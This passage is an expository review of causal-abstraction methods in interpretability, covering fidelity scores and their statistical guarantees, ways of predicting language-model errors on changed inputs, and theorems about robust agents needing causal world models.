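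Rarer errors take more interventions to detect. The researchers compiled transformers that rank lists of 2 to 15 numbers, and gave them an explanation that was correct except that it assigned the first number the highest rank instead of the lowest when that number was the smallest. In a list of ten, this happens one time in ten. The number of interventions needed to detect the mistake with 95% reliability was roughly 2.5 times the length of the list. It depended on how rare the mistake was, not on the size or complexity of the transformer.

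If an explanation is wrong on a share p of cases, the chance that n random tests all miss the error is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one error, this has to fall to 0.05, which takes about 3/p tests. With p = 0.01, that is about 300 tests, while 30 tests would find the error only 26% of the time. An error that occurs once in a million cases would take about three million tests. Even if a test finds such an error, the CAE score barely changes because it is an average.

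### What the benchmark leaves out

A low CAE supports a particular high-level model and abstraction map, both of which people wrote for the benchmark. As with IIA, a sufficiently contrived map can still produce a good score.

Several of the maps are close to trivial. The gas simulator already reports pressure, volume and temperature, and the map copies them unchanged. The 6502 is the most disappointing example. All three of its models expose the same registers and status flags, so the comparison does not address which transistors make up a register, the kind of organisation that Jonas and Kording had hoped to recover. The test of omitted variables is also limited outside the six small cases, because at most two of the ten systems contain any such variables. The paper contradicts itself about one of those two, the logic circuit.

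The systems are also simple in other ways. Every high-level model is deterministic, and the only neural network is a compiled one that ranks three numbers. Some of the "broken" variants only add random noise to the detailed system, which arguably makes an explanation less precise without making it wrong. The same team chose the systems, designed the failures and invented the measure that passed every test. The researchers suggest that future versions include systems from other groups and perhaps blind evaluations.

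Researchers also have no agreed standard to compare CAE with. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of open problems for statisticians, notes that there is no consensus on how to judge whether an explanation of a network is complete, minimal or general. It suggests that statisticians develop a measure like the "variance explained" of a regression.

### Guarantees for a fidelity score

*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) warns that single, unstable estimates can create unjustified confidence in a model's safety. An ordinary 95% confidence interval only partly addresses this, because it assumes the researcher fixed the number of tests in advance. Someone who checks the score after every hundred interventions and stops when it looks good will tend to stop when chance has inflated it.

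*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) replaces the ordinary confidence interval with a confidence sequence, which remains valid however often the researcher checks the results and whenever the tests stop. One way to construct it is to imagine a gambler who bets against each possible value of the true score. If a value is correct, the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever multiplying the starting money by 20. The method rules out a value once the gambler has multiplied the money by 20 betting against it.

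Asiaee tested simplified versions of a network that recognises handwritten digits. These versions kept 64, 128 or 256 of the 512 neurons in one layer. Each test replaced some of the kept neurons' values with their values on another image, in both the original and the simplified network, and checked whether both networks gave the same answer. The best simplified version, which kept 256 neurons, agreed with the original 99% of the time when each neuron's value had a 10% chance of being replaced. The betting method needed 64 tests to certify that agreement was at least 90%, while a simpler method needed 1,141.

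When the chance of a swap rose to 50%, the same version agreed only 69% of the time, and no simplified version came close to 90%. A fidelity score depends on the inputs and interventions it averages over, so it means little unless researchers state both, as Asiaee's method requires.

The method also lets researchers concentrate on interventions that they suspect will cause failures. If they test one kind four times as often as the stated plan requires, each of those results counts for a quarter as much. This weighting keeps the average unbiased, but concentrating on likely failures needed more tests in Asiaee's comparison. A sampler that learned from past failures took a median of 3,800 tests to certify a good explanation, compared with 1,217 for random sampling, and 118 to reject a bad one, compared with 88. Each median comes from only five runs.

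An explanation can have a certified score and still be wrong. In GPT-2 Small, Asiaee tested sets of attention heads, the components that move information between words, on the task of continuing a sentence with the right name. Restoring 3 heads recovered 96.4% of the normal behaviour and restoring 13 recovered 97.2%, and both sets passed the 90% mark after about 100 tests. The certificates can't be used to determine which set better describes how the model produces the name. Asiaee says the method solves the problem of estimation but not of identification, which is whether the evidence is enough to determine the explanation.

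### Stating the assumptions

Lin and Liu argue that researchers often present a good score as if it settled identification. In their audit of ten papers, eight relied wholly or partly on such a score without separately stating the assumptions that would justify a causal conclusion. They want every paper that makes a causal claim to say so in its abstract, name the strategy behind the claim, and list its assumptions. They also want the paper to test at least one assumption or say what would count against it, and to explain what changes if the assumptions fail. Economists already follow a similar norm, which hasn't ended their disputes but does let critics see which assumption to challenge.

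Joshi and colleagues make a similar proposal and illustrate it with a model that refuses harmful requests. If a classifier can predict refusals from the activations in some layer, those activations contain information about refusal. If changing them changes how often the model refuses, they affect refusal on the prompts tested. Neither result shows that the activations are the only mechanism behind refusal, or that this mechanism will work against a new jailbreak (a prompt written to get around the model's safeguards). Anyone relying on the mechanism to keep a model safe would need evidence about new jailbreaks.

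Lin and Liu expect the objection that a compulsory list of assumptions would turn into boilerplate, and they ask reviewers to distinguish real tests from box-ticking. For example, a researcher who claimed to have found the carry in Llama would have to assume that the map could not have succeeded equally well without a carry. Sutter and colleagues tested that assumption by training maps to change the answer by 7 instead of 10, and the assumption failed.

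## Price comparison in language models and the prediction of failures

People who deploy a language model want to know which unfamiliar questions it will get wrong. The best evidence that high-level causal models help predict these errors grew out of a small price-comparison task. The prompt tells the language model to say yes only if an item costs between two amounts, such as $3.00 and $8.00, and then gives the item's price.

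The obvious high-level model has two yes-or-no variables. P is yes if the price is above the lower bound, and Q is yes if it is below the upper bound. The answer is yes if P and Q are both yes.

An interchange intervention can test whether a language model stores P. Suppose the base question is whether 2.00 lies between 3.00 and 8.00, so P is no, Q is yes, and the answer is no. The source question is whether 5.00 lies between 1.00 and 6.00, so P is yes. Copying P from the source into the base makes both variables yes, which changes the high-level model's answer to yes. If the language model stores P in some part of its activations, copying that part from the source run into the base run should change its answer to yes too.

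### The price task in Alpaca

In 2023, *Interpretability at Scale* ran this test on Alpaca, an early instruction-following model with 7 billion parameters. Alpaca answered 85% of the questions correctly. The paper compared four high-level models, all of which answer every question correctly. For each high-level model, DAS learned rotations at several layers and positions in the prompt, and the table shows the highest resulting IIA.

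| What the high-level model stores | Best IIA | IIA with a random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the price is above the lower bound | 90% | about 50% |
| The result of each of the two checks | 86% | about 50% |
| The midpoint between the bounds | 70% | about 60% |
| Both bounds, as a single range | 72% | about 60% |

The two causal models that check the price against a bound fit Alpaca much better than the other two. They fit best around layer 10, shortly after the price in the prompt, and again at the last token. Alpaca apparently checked the bounds soon after reading the price and later copied the results to the last token, where it produces the answer.

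Several controls support this. A rotation learned for the bounds 5.49 and 8.49 worked equally well for 2.51 and 5.51. IIA stayed at 83% when the researchers put irrelevant text before the question, and also when they asked for "True" or "False" instead of "yes" or "no". They also ran DAS on a model of the same design with random weights. IIA there reached at most 69%, barely more than the 66% from always giving the most common answer, and fell to 0% when the prompts were changed. These controls rule out the accidental structure that DAS can exploit in a large random network, but they don't rule out a parasite feature, which can also carry over to new inputs.

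### Different algorithms for different inputs

The highest-scoring model in the table has no variable for the upper bound, which it checks only in the final step. The researchers suggest that the fuller model scored lower because aligning two variables at once is harder.

A high-level model can often gain accuracy by describing less of the network's computation. In the extreme case, the model has one variable that holds the finished answer, and its last step repeats that answer. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, call this the trivial model, because it can be perfectly accurate while the network remains a black box.

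They also asked whether a high-level model with an IIA of 70% is mostly right or a completely misleading account of the network. They trained GPT-2 Small to add three numbers from 1 to 10 without mistakes, then searched each layer for the numbers and their sums. They could locate each of the three numbers separately up to layer 4, but only the total by layer 11. In the layers between, every number and sum except the total matched some of the time, which suggested that the network was at different stages of the calculation for different inputs.

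Their solution is a combined model that uses different algorithms for different inputs. Such a model might, for example, add the first two numbers first when the first number is small, and the last two first when it is larger. The researchers build it as follows:

1. For each candidate algorithm, test the swaps between every pair of inputs.
2. Collect the inputs on which the algorithm's swaps succeed most often, and stop before the average success rate falls below a chosen threshold.
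3. Assign this group of inputs to the algorithm with the largest group, then repeat with the remaining inputs and algorithms.
4. Give any inputs left over to the trivial model.

The combined model's strength is the share of inputs it assigns to models other than the trivial one. Raising the threshold makes the explanation more accurate but usually lowers its strength.

On a second task, GPT-2 Small evaluated 64 logical formulas. When the researchers required every swap to succeed, each single algorithm covered at most about half of the formulas, while one combination of algorithms covered 75% and another covered 88%. When only 80% of swaps had to succeed, the single algorithms already covered every formula, so combining them did not increase coverage.

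An algorithm can therefore describe a large group of inputs exactly even when its IIA over all inputs is imperfect. But the procedure forms its groups from the results of the swaps, and it averages only over swaps between inputs in the same group. It doesn't identify what the inputs in a group have in common, so finding out which algorithm applies to a new input requires more swaps. A combined model summarizes the 64 formulas well, but it is of little use for other inputs unless someone finds a rule that predicts the groups.

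### Whether the less accurate model can explain more

Alpaca's two-bound model is only four percentage points less accurate than the one-bound model, but it is the better explanation because it accounts for both halves of the task.

Choosing between models is harder when the simpler one is less accurate. The two-bound model always gives the right answer, so it cannot reproduce Alpaca's errors on 15% of the questions. According to *Interpretability at Scale*, a high-level model could reach an IIA of 100% on such a network if it also explained the errors, but this would require adding to the model whatever causes them.

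Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, measured how much the simpler kind of explanation leaves out. They tested sub-networks, or circuits, of GPT-2 Small on the task of completing a sentence with the correct one of two names. The circuits gave the same answer as the full model on 97.3–99.5% of the prompts that the model got right, but on only 11.4–41.7% of those it got wrong.

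An average score hides this because errors are rare. On one test set of 26,000 prompts, the model made only 225 errors, and the best-known circuit for the task reproduced 14% of them. Adding 63 more components, each an attention head at a particular position in the sentence, raised this to 75% and reduced agreement on the correct answers by less than half a percentage point.

Some of the gap may arise because many errors are close calls, where any simplification could change the answer. Zhang and colleagues checked this by comparing errors with equally close correct answers. The gap shrank or disappeared on some multiple-choice tasks, but it remained on the names.

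So the small circuit better explains how GPT-2 Small finds the right name, while the larger one better explains its mistakes. Predicting mistakes alone may not require the larger circuit. If a network tends to depart from its usual method when it fails, a simple model of that method is enough to detect the departure.

### Two ways to predict an error

In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) developed this idea into two methods and tested them mainly on Llama 3 8B. Both methods start from a high-level model that researchers have already located in the network using ordinary questions.

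The first method is counterfactual simulation. On the price task, with a lira sign in place of the dollar sign, it works roughly like this:

1. Use DAS on dollar questions that Llama answered correctly to find where it stores P and Q.
2. Ask a lira question, such as whether 5 lira lies between 3 and 8 lira. Suppose Llama says yes. If it used its normal method, P and Q must both be yes.
3. Take a dollar question that Llama answered correctly and in which only P is no, such as whether 2 dollars lies between 3 and 8 dollars. Copy P from the lira run into this run.
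4. If the answer changes to yes, the lira run did store P as yes. If the answer stays no, Llama probably reached its lira answer in some other way.
5. Repeat this with more dollar questions, and do the same for Q. The more often the expected answer appears, the more likely the lira answer is to be correct.

The second method, value probing, needs no swaps once the variables have been found. It trains a simple classifier to predict the value of P from the part of the activations that stores it, using questions that Llama answered correctly. On a new question, the score is the probability that the classifier assigns to its prediction. The activations look normal if the classifier predicts yes with a probability of 98%, but a probability of 55% means that they lie between the patterns for yes and no, so Llama's answer is suspect.

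The study compared these methods with two established ones, confidence scores and ordinary probes. A confidence score is the probability Llama assigns to its own answer. An ordinary probe learns to tell right answers from wrong ones using the activations at a chosen position, in this study the end of the prompt. Training it requires examples of wrong answers, which the two new methods don't need.

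There were five tasks:

- **Prices:** say whether a price lies between two bounds. The variables are P and Q.
- **Names:** find the name that a sentence does not repeat. The variable is whether the repeated name came first or second.
- **Cities:** name the country a city is in. The variable is the country.
- **Exam:** answer multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. The variable is the position of the chosen option.
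- **Harry Potter:** obey an instruction to pretend not to know the books, when asked which book a passage comes from. The variable is whether to refuse.

The researchers then changed details that should not affect the answer. In one example on Huang and colleagues' poster, Llama answers an abstract algebra question correctly when the options are labeled A to D, but chooses a wrong option when they are labeled Alpha, Bravo, Charlie and Delta.

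### Results on ordinary and changed questions

The study scores each method by AUC-ROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the chance that a method gives a randomly chosen right answer a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Suppose two right answers score 0.9 and 0.6, and two wrong ones score 0.7 and 0.2. The right answer scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUC-ROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

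The table shows six of the ten changes. In each cell, the first figure is for ordinary questions and the second is for changed ones. The figures for confidence scores come from whichever version did best in each setting.

| Task and change | Llama's accuracy | Confidence score | Ordinary probe | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prices: lira sign | 96% → 91% | 0.80 → 0.63 | 0.96 → 0.63 | 0.91 → 0.86 |
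| Names: Chinese names | 98% → 83% | 0.94 → 0.77 | 0.82 → 0.61 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| Cities: prompt in Japanese | 90% → 86% | 0.84 → 0.91 | 0.90 → 0.81 | 0.92 → 0.94 |
| Cities: examples only from Suriname | 90% → 72% | 0.84 → 0.74 | 0.90 → 0.86 | 0.92 → 0.93 |
| Exam: misleading fifth option | 65% → 55% | 0.81 → 0.77 | 0.80 → 0.69 | 0.79 → 0.81 |
| Harry Potter: reworded request | 97% → 92% | 0.68 → 0.74 | 0.94 → 0.65 | 0.92 → 0.77 |

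On ordinary questions, counterfactual simulation had no clear advantage. The probe did better on prices and Harry Potter, and confidence scores did slightly better on the exam. On changed questions, the probe often lost most of its ability to detect errors, while counterfactual simulation usually remained effective. It was the best method for eight of the ten changes, with an average gain of 13.84% over earlier methods, or about 0.14 on the AUC-ROC scale.

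Value probing did much less well, with an average AUC-ROC of about 0.75 over the ten changes, compared with 0.72 for the simplest confidence score and 0.71 for the probe. The result for the lira sign also depends on how the researchers read Llama's answer. Counterfactual simulation reached 0.86 when they extracted the yes or no from the text, but only 0.62 when they used the probabilities of the first words, which is no better than a confidence score.

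### What the gain depends on

These results are good evidence that the parts of a network that produce its answers are also the best places to look for signs of error. They are weaker evidence that high-level models are useful, for several reasons.

On three of the five tasks, the high-level model is nearly trivial. Its variable is the country, the chosen option or the decision to refuse, which is more or less the answer just before Llama outputs it, so the model doesn't explain how Llama computes that answer. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they have only partial mechanisms for these tasks, and find it encouraging that partial knowledge helps at all.

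In the price and name tasks, the high-level model is an algorithm that computes the right answer. Anyone who has the algorithm can detect every error by comparing its answers with Llama's, without looking inside Llama. The method would be most valuable on tasks where the right answer is hard to compute. The exam is the closest of the five to such a task, and the method's advantage there was small.

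The method can also miss errors that arise within the normal mechanism. Counterfactual simulation checks whether the stored variable supports Llama's own answer. Suppose Llama misreads a price, stores P as no with high confidence, and answers no. A swap would confirm that P was no, and the wrong answer would get a high score.

The high-level model for prices may not be quite right for Llama either. When P is no, Llama seems to answer no without checking Q. This shortcut never changes the answer, because both checks have to succeed, but it changes what Q should contain.

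Finally, predicting an error doesn't prevent it. Llama gave as many wrong answers after the study as before, so the study does not show that a high-level model makes a network more robust. A warning can still make the larger system more reliable if a person or another program handles the suspect answers. Llama gets about 90 of 1,000 lira questions wrong. A detector that caught 80% of the wrong answers but also flagged 20% of the right ones would flag 72 errors and 182 correct answers. The error rate among the remaining 746 answers would fall from 9% to about 2.4%, but somebody would have to check the 254 flagged answers. The study's test sets contained equal numbers of right and wrong answers, so its scores do not reflect how much checking would be needed.

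### Later tests on code and images

Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, tried both methods on a more practical problem. Two language models, Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b, wrote programs and then judged with a single yes or no whether each program was correct. The balanced accuracies of these judgements were only 57% to 74%, so a way to tell which judgements to trust would be useful. The high-level model had one variable, the verdict, so it was again close to trivial.

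When the methods were trained on programs in one language and tested on programs in another, the original finding held for Qwen3-Coder. The probe's AUC-ROC fell from 0.76 to 0.67, while both causal methods fell only to 0.73. The causal methods' lead depended on finding the right part of the activations, because random parts of the same size scored between 0.48 and 0.61. For gpt-oss, neither causal method was significantly better than the best alternative.

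The methods had more difficulty moving from one collection of programming problems to another. When they were trained on competition problems and tested on practical tasks, every trained method scored below 0.5 for Qwen3-Coder, which is worse than guessing. In the other direction, the causal methods reached 0.68 and 0.70, about the same as plain confidence. Most of the causal methods' advantage came from recognising which problems Qwen3-Coder tends to misjudge. They were poor at separating its right and wrong verdicts on different solutions to the same problem.

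Huang and colleagues found that locations with a higher IIA usually predicted errors better, except when IIA was already close to 100%. Campos and colleagues found the opposite in gpt-oss. Layers with an IIA of 91–95% predicted errors no better than random parts of the activations, while layers with an IIA of 54–64% did somewhat better. Evidently, a location that controls the model's verdict need not carry much information about whether that verdict is right. Huang and colleagues suggest using prediction as a second test when two candidate locations have a similar IIA, and the gpt-oss results are a good reason to do so.

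Other researchers use circuits to predict how well a whole network will perform after a change. In *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?*, Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026) compared the circuits that an image classifier uses for the same object in different styles of picture. A classifier scored well if its circuit for each kind of object stayed the same across styles and differed from its circuits for other objects. On one set of images, ranking 48 classifiers by this score gave a correlation of 0.88 with their ranking by accuracy on unfamiliar styles. The best of three standard measures of similarity between activations gave 0.58. *Inside-Out* also uses circuits to choose and monitor vision models when new data is unlabelled. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) reports related results for language models in three case studies.

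Such predictions do not always require causal interventions. In *Causation Does Not Imply Correlation*, Kaufmann, Li and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers to judge whether brackets were balanced. The training examples fitted more than one rule, but the researchers could predict how a network would treat unfamiliar examples just by observing its attention patterns. Whether interventions provide a more useful signal than observation has to be tested for each task.

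Researchers have also proposed using the same knowledge to prevent failures. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, suggests identifying the components that help a network on unfamiliar inputs, then restricting the network to them or rewarding their use during training. This would directly test whether a causal description can make a network more robust, but the approach could easily fail if the circuit does not generalize to new inputs. Joshi and colleagues point to circuits that researchers confirmed on one set of inputs but that proved brittle when the inputs changed.

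## Agents in changed conditions: whether robustness requires a causal model

Many researchers think that robust systems have to learn the causal structure of their surroundings. In this view, the high-level model describes the world in which a system acts, and the low-level data are pixels and sensor readings. Supporting this view therefore requires different evidence from supporting a claim about what a network's neurons do.

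### Mechanisms that change one at a time

Causal representation learning tries to build systems that learn causal models from data. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues, 2021) explains the reasoning with an example about weather stations. High places are colder than low ones. Austria and Switzerland have different mixes of high and low stations, so their temperature records differ, but altitude affects temperature in much the same way in both countries.

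Suppose we sort altitudes and temperatures into ten bands each. A causal model stores how common each altitude is, which takes 9 free numbers because the ten shares add up to 1. It also stores how likely each temperature is at each altitude, which takes another 90. A causal model trained on Austrian data has to relearn only the first 9 for Switzerland. A model that instead stores how common each temperature is, and how likely each altitude is at that temperature, fits the Austrian data equally well but generally has to relearn all 99.

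Schölkopf and colleagues rely on two ideas. Under the principle of independent causal mechanisms, the processes that generate data neither influence nor carry information about one another. Under the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis, small changes in the data distribution usually come from changes in only a few of these processes. For instance, a change in lighting can alter every pixel of an image while changing only one causal variable.

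*An Analysis of the Adaptation Speed of Causal Models* (2020) tested whether causal models adapt faster, and found a large advantage when the change affects the cause, such as the mix of altitudes in the weather example. If the climate warmed instead, the causal model would have to relearn the 90 numbers and could keep only 9.

An image classifier that lacks the right variables can fail when conditions change. Suppose a training set has equal numbers of cows and camels, with 95% of the cows on grass and 95% of the camels on sand. A classifier that looks only at the ground is right 95% of the time. If a classifier that looks only at the animal's shape is right 90% of the time, ordinary training favours the ground. But if 95% of the cows in the test photographs are on sand and 95% of the camels are on grass, the first classifier falls to 5%, while the second should stay at about 90%, because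 cows still look like cows. A system that represented the animal and the ground separately would only have to relearn which animals stand where.

Schölkopf and colleagues also consider the objection that a huge model could be trained on so many situations that it copes with all of them. They reply that nobody can test in advance whether the training data are varied enough, and that the error on an unseen kind of change can be arbitrarily large. This is true, but causal methods face a similar problem. As *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020) points out, a method with no data from the new conditions must assume that something stays the same.

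### What the theorem assumes

In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) proved that an agent that copes with enough changes in its conditions must have learned an approximate causal model, whatever its design or training. If they are right, a huge model that coped with those changes would have done causal learning implicitly rather than avoiding the need for it.

The theorem applies under these conditions:

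- The environment is a set of variables with causal links and no loops. The set includes every common cause of the variables in it.
- The agent makes a decision, possibly after observing some of the variables. The decision affects the payoff but not the environment.
- No single way of deciding is best for every possible environment.
- A shift sets a variable to a value, or transforms its value without regard to the other variables. Shifts can also be lotteries between such changes.
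- The agent knows which shift has occurred.

An agent's regret is the average payoff of the best possible decisions minus the average payoff of its own. The theorem states that, in almost all environments, if an agent has zero regret under all these shifts, its decisions determine the causal links and probabilities of every variable that influences the payoff. The exceptions occur only with finely tuned numbers, as when a variable changes how widely payoffs vary but never their average.

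### A farmer, a gate and a flood

A farmer can harvest now or wait for a better crop. A flood would ruin the crop if she waited.

| | Field floods | Field stays dry |
|---|---|---|
| Harvest now | 6 | 6 |
| Wait | 0 | 10 |

She should harvest now if the probability of a flood is above 0.4, because waiting is then worth less than 6 on average. A sluice gate upstream is open half the time. The field floods with probability 0.8 when the gate is open and 0.2 when it is closed.

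An observer knows the payoffs but none of these probabilities. The observer can recover all three by announcing lotteries and asking the farmer what she would do:

1. With probability q someone opens the gate, and otherwise someone keeps the field dry. The probability of a flood is 0.8q, so the farmer switches from waiting to harvesting at q = 0.5. The observer divides 0.4 by 0.5 and gets 0.8.
2. With probability q someone closes the gate, and otherwise someone floods the field. The probability of a flood is 1 − 0.8q, so the farmer switches from harvesting to waiting at q = 0.75. The observer calculates 1 − 0.6/0.75 and gets 0.2.
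3. With probability q nobody interferes, and otherwise someone keeps the field dry. The farmer switches at q = 0.8, which implies that the field normally floods half the time. Because 0.5 is halfway between 0.2 and 0.8, the gate must be open half the time.

The first two answers differ, so the gate affects the flooding. The proof handles larger environments the same way, working backwards from the payoff to its direct causes, then to their causes.

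The farmer could not have made these decisions from correlations alone. A neighbour with the same records might believe that floods cause open gates, because a warden opens the gate to drain the flooded field. The records fit this belief equally well. But if someone closes the gate by hand, the neighbour still expects a flood with probability 0.5 and harvests for a payoff of 6, although waiting would bring 8 on average.

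Real agents make mistakes, so Richens and Everitt also proved a version that allows small regrets. If the farmer's regret is at most 0.5, she may switch anywhere between flood probabilities of 0.35 and 0.45. A switch at q = 0.5 in the first lottery then implies only that an open gate causes a flood with probability 0.7 to 0.9. If her regret is at most 0.05, the range narrows to 0.79 to 0.81. In general, for small regrets, the error shrinks in proportion to the regret, and the recovered model may omit weak causal links. If the allowed regret is large, we may learn nothing about the gate from the farmer's choices, because she can harvest immediately every time and never lose more than 4.

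### From a causal model back to robustness

Richens and Everitt give a separate proof of the converse, that an agent with a causal model will be robust. Given the true causal model, an agent can work out the best decision under any shift of the kinds considered, and a slightly wrong model leads to decisions with small regret.

This second result concerns what the model makes possible, since an agent could know all the probabilities and still calculate badly or never consult them. The agent also has to know what has changed. The theorem that robustness requires a causal model assumes the agent is given this information. The LessWrong post *summary of robust agents learn causal world model* criticises this assumption as unnatural, since real agents have to detect changes through their senses. One of the paper's authors replied that coping with an unknown change is strictly harder than coping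 with a known one, so an agent that manages it must have learned at least as much. This answers the objection to the theorem, but it doesn't show that a causal model is enough for robustness in practice.

Robustness to every shift is also a very strong requirement. Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have all received an unfamiliar treatment. To keep making good decisions without retraining, the doctor has to know how the treatment affects diseases and how diseases cause symptoms. But a classifier that copes with new backgrounds has been shown to handle shifts in only one variable, so the theorem does not imply that it has a full causal model. Richens and Everitt expect that agents robust to fewer shifts have learned some of the causal structure, which seems reasonable, though the proof doesn't establish how much.

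### Whose variables, and where the model is

The LessWrong post's main objection is that the theorem concerns behaviour, while "world model" suggests a part of the agent that represents the world. For example, the farmer might carry a card that lists when to switch under each lottery. The card does not list the probability of a flood, but anyone who knows the payoffs can calculate it from the card. Richens and Everitt call the agent's policy "informationally equivalent" to a causal model, and this is the right way to read their result. The result does not show where in a network the model is, or whether the network uses it. Researchers use interchange interventions to investigate both questions.

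The recovered model also depends on the analyst's choice of variables. The post gives the hypothetical example of questioning a person or a language model about sodium intake and blood pressure, and then about dietary habits and life expectancy. The procedure would produce a causal model for each pair of variables, but the person or language model might not use either one.

For the same reason, the theorem doesn't show that robust agents have high-level models. If the analyst listed molecules as the variables, and the agent coped with every shift in them, the result would be a causal model of molecules. If the list included an ambiguous aggregate such as total cholesterol, shifts in it would not have definite effects. Lorenz and Tull cite this theorem and its 2025 successor among the evidence that AI systems acting in the world rely on causal structure "at the right level of abstraction".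 The theorems support the claim about causal structure (the successor only in part), but they don't support the claim about level, because the analyst sets the level by choosing the variables.

### Agents that pursue many goals

The farmer's decision does not change the gate or the flood, but a robot's actions constantly change its surroundings. In 2025, Ceriscioli and Mohan extended the theorem to sequences of decisions that affect the environment, according to *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026).

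*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that face new goals in an environment that stays the same. The environment has a finite number of states, the agent can see the current state, and each action leads to other states with fixed probabilities. A goal is a sequence of up to n sub-goals, or a choice between such sequences. The agent has a failure rate δ if, on every goal, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent.

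Their proof again uses choices. Suppose a robot pushes a door that opens with an unknown probability, and it may aim either for at most 30 openings in 100 pushes or for more than 30. Its choice indicates which outcome is more likely. Repeating the question with other numbers narrows down the probability. If P is the true probability that an action leads to a certain state, the estimate recovered from the agent's choices has an error of at most

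√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For an agent that succeeds half as often as the best possible one on goals with 101 sub-goals, this gives an error of at most 0.1 when P is 0.5. Reducing this bound to 0.01 takes 10,001 sub-goals. For a rare event with P = 0.001, the bound for the 101-sub-goal agent is about 0.006, which is larger than P, so the agent might not have learned that the event can happen at all. Rare events are often the important ones for safety.

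An agent that cares only about the immediate result of its next action is an exception. Richens and colleagues prove that nobody can recover any of the probabilities from such an agent's choices, even if it always chooses perfectly.

They tested the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the recovered probabilities were still accurate on average and improved as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

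The paper suggests that such models could be extracted from capable agents and used to check whether plans are safe. This would require only the agent's choices, not access to the network's weights. But the output is a table of probabilities. The table for the test environment has 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 entries, and one for a realistic environment would have far too many for a person to read, so somebody would still have to find a high-level description of it.

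The model also contains less causal information than the one in the earlier theorem. If the gate and the flood always change in the same time step, an agent can't tell from a table of what follows each action which one causes the other. It can pursue any goal in that environment without knowing, but if someone starts operating the gate by hand, it needs to know. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments takes strictly more causal knowledge than pursuing new goals in an old one.

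Later work relaxes other assumptions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) covers agents that see only part of their environment. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) covers agents that choose partly at random, and assumes only a limit on their average regret. Its results still can't generally identify causal relations between variables that change at the same time.

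### Finding the variables in raw data

A camera supplies only pixels, so the learner has to find variables such as "gate" and "flood" as well as the links between them. Schölkopf and colleagues note that this problem has infinitely many solutions when all the data come from unchanging conditions.

For example, suppose two independent factors produce an image, and each follows the same bell curve. Rotating the two axes by any angle gives two new factors that are also independent and follow the same bell curve, so a learner can't tell from more images of the same kind which pair is the real one. In the two-neuron network that stored its inputs at an angle of 20 degrees, swapping values revealed the right axes. The image learner needs some comparable information about the world.

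*Who Guards the Guardians?* (2026) lists information and assumptions that make recovery possible in theory, including extra labels, the order of events in time, and the assumption that each mechanism involves few variables. Data from several environments can also help. *Linear Causal Representation Learning by Topological Ordering, Pruning, and Disentanglement* (2025) proves that, in a linear setting, data from at least as many environments as there are hidden variables are enough to recover those variables and their causal graph, up to certain ambiguities. Like most such theorems, this one assumes unlimited data.

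Without further assumptions, some ambiguity always remains. *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (2026) explains that, at best, each learned variable corresponds to one true variable, but in an unknown order and on an unknown scale. This is usually harmless, just as a thermometer works in Celsius or Fahrenheit. In weaker cases, the method recovers only blocks of variables, and a block might mix the gate with the water level. *Multi-Domain Empirical Bayes for Linearly-Mixed Causal Representations* (2026) notes that most of this theory does not assume that the learner knows the causal graph or which variables the interventions changed.

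Even recovery in this technical sense may not be enough. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) constructs an example in which the hidden variables are identifiable, but a causal model of them still wrongly predicts the effects of interventions. Ruling this out takes additional assumptions.

### A box with a lamp and a camera

Most researchers test these methods on synthetic data that they generate to fit the method's assumptions. Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025), in *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, used a real optical experiment instead. A lamp shines through two rotating polarising filters onto a camera. The researchers set the brightness of the red, green and blue light and the angles of the two filters, so they knew the true values of all five inputs.

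They chose one method from each of three families: those that rely on interventions, those that rely on several simultaneous views of the same system, and those that rely on sequences over time. None of the three methods consistently recovered the five inputs.

The researchers gave the intervention-based method 60,000 images, including 10,000 for interventions on each input. They also tried it on images from a simulator that modeled the same box without the noise.

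| | Simulated images | Real images |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between recovered and true inputs (1 is perfect) | 0.891 | 0.285 |
| Errors in the recovered causal graph | 2.0 | 7.6 |

The method seems to have failed because of noise from the lamp and camera, since it assumes that the same inputs always produce exactly the same image. Most of the methods failed on the simulated data too. The method that compares several views could not separate the angles of the two filters, even when one view included a sensor that measured the second angle almost perfectly.

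The images contained the necessary information, since an ordinary network trained with the right answers could read all five inputs from them. The methods failed to find the variables without being told what they were. Gamella and colleagues point out that success on their box would not guarantee success elsewhere, but that a method that fails on such a simple system will probably fail on harder ones. Their experiment tests only how inputs turn into images, because the researchers chose the causal relations among the inputs.

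Progress is also hard to measure. *Who Guards the Guardians?* examined metrics of how well a method recovers the true variables and found that each one fails in at least one common evaluation setting.

### Tests under changed conditions

A representation could improve robustness without recovering the true variables exactly. *Learning Robust Intervention Representations with Delta Embeddings* (2025) represents actions by the changes they cause. It reports good results on the Causal Triplet benchmark, which tests new combinations of actions and objects (opening a drawer, after training on opening doors and closing drawers) and entirely new kinds of object. *CausalVAE as a Plug-in for World Models* (2026) adds a module with an explicit causal graph to several systems that predict how a scene will change after an action. The module improved generalisation and made predictions about alternative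 actions more consistent.

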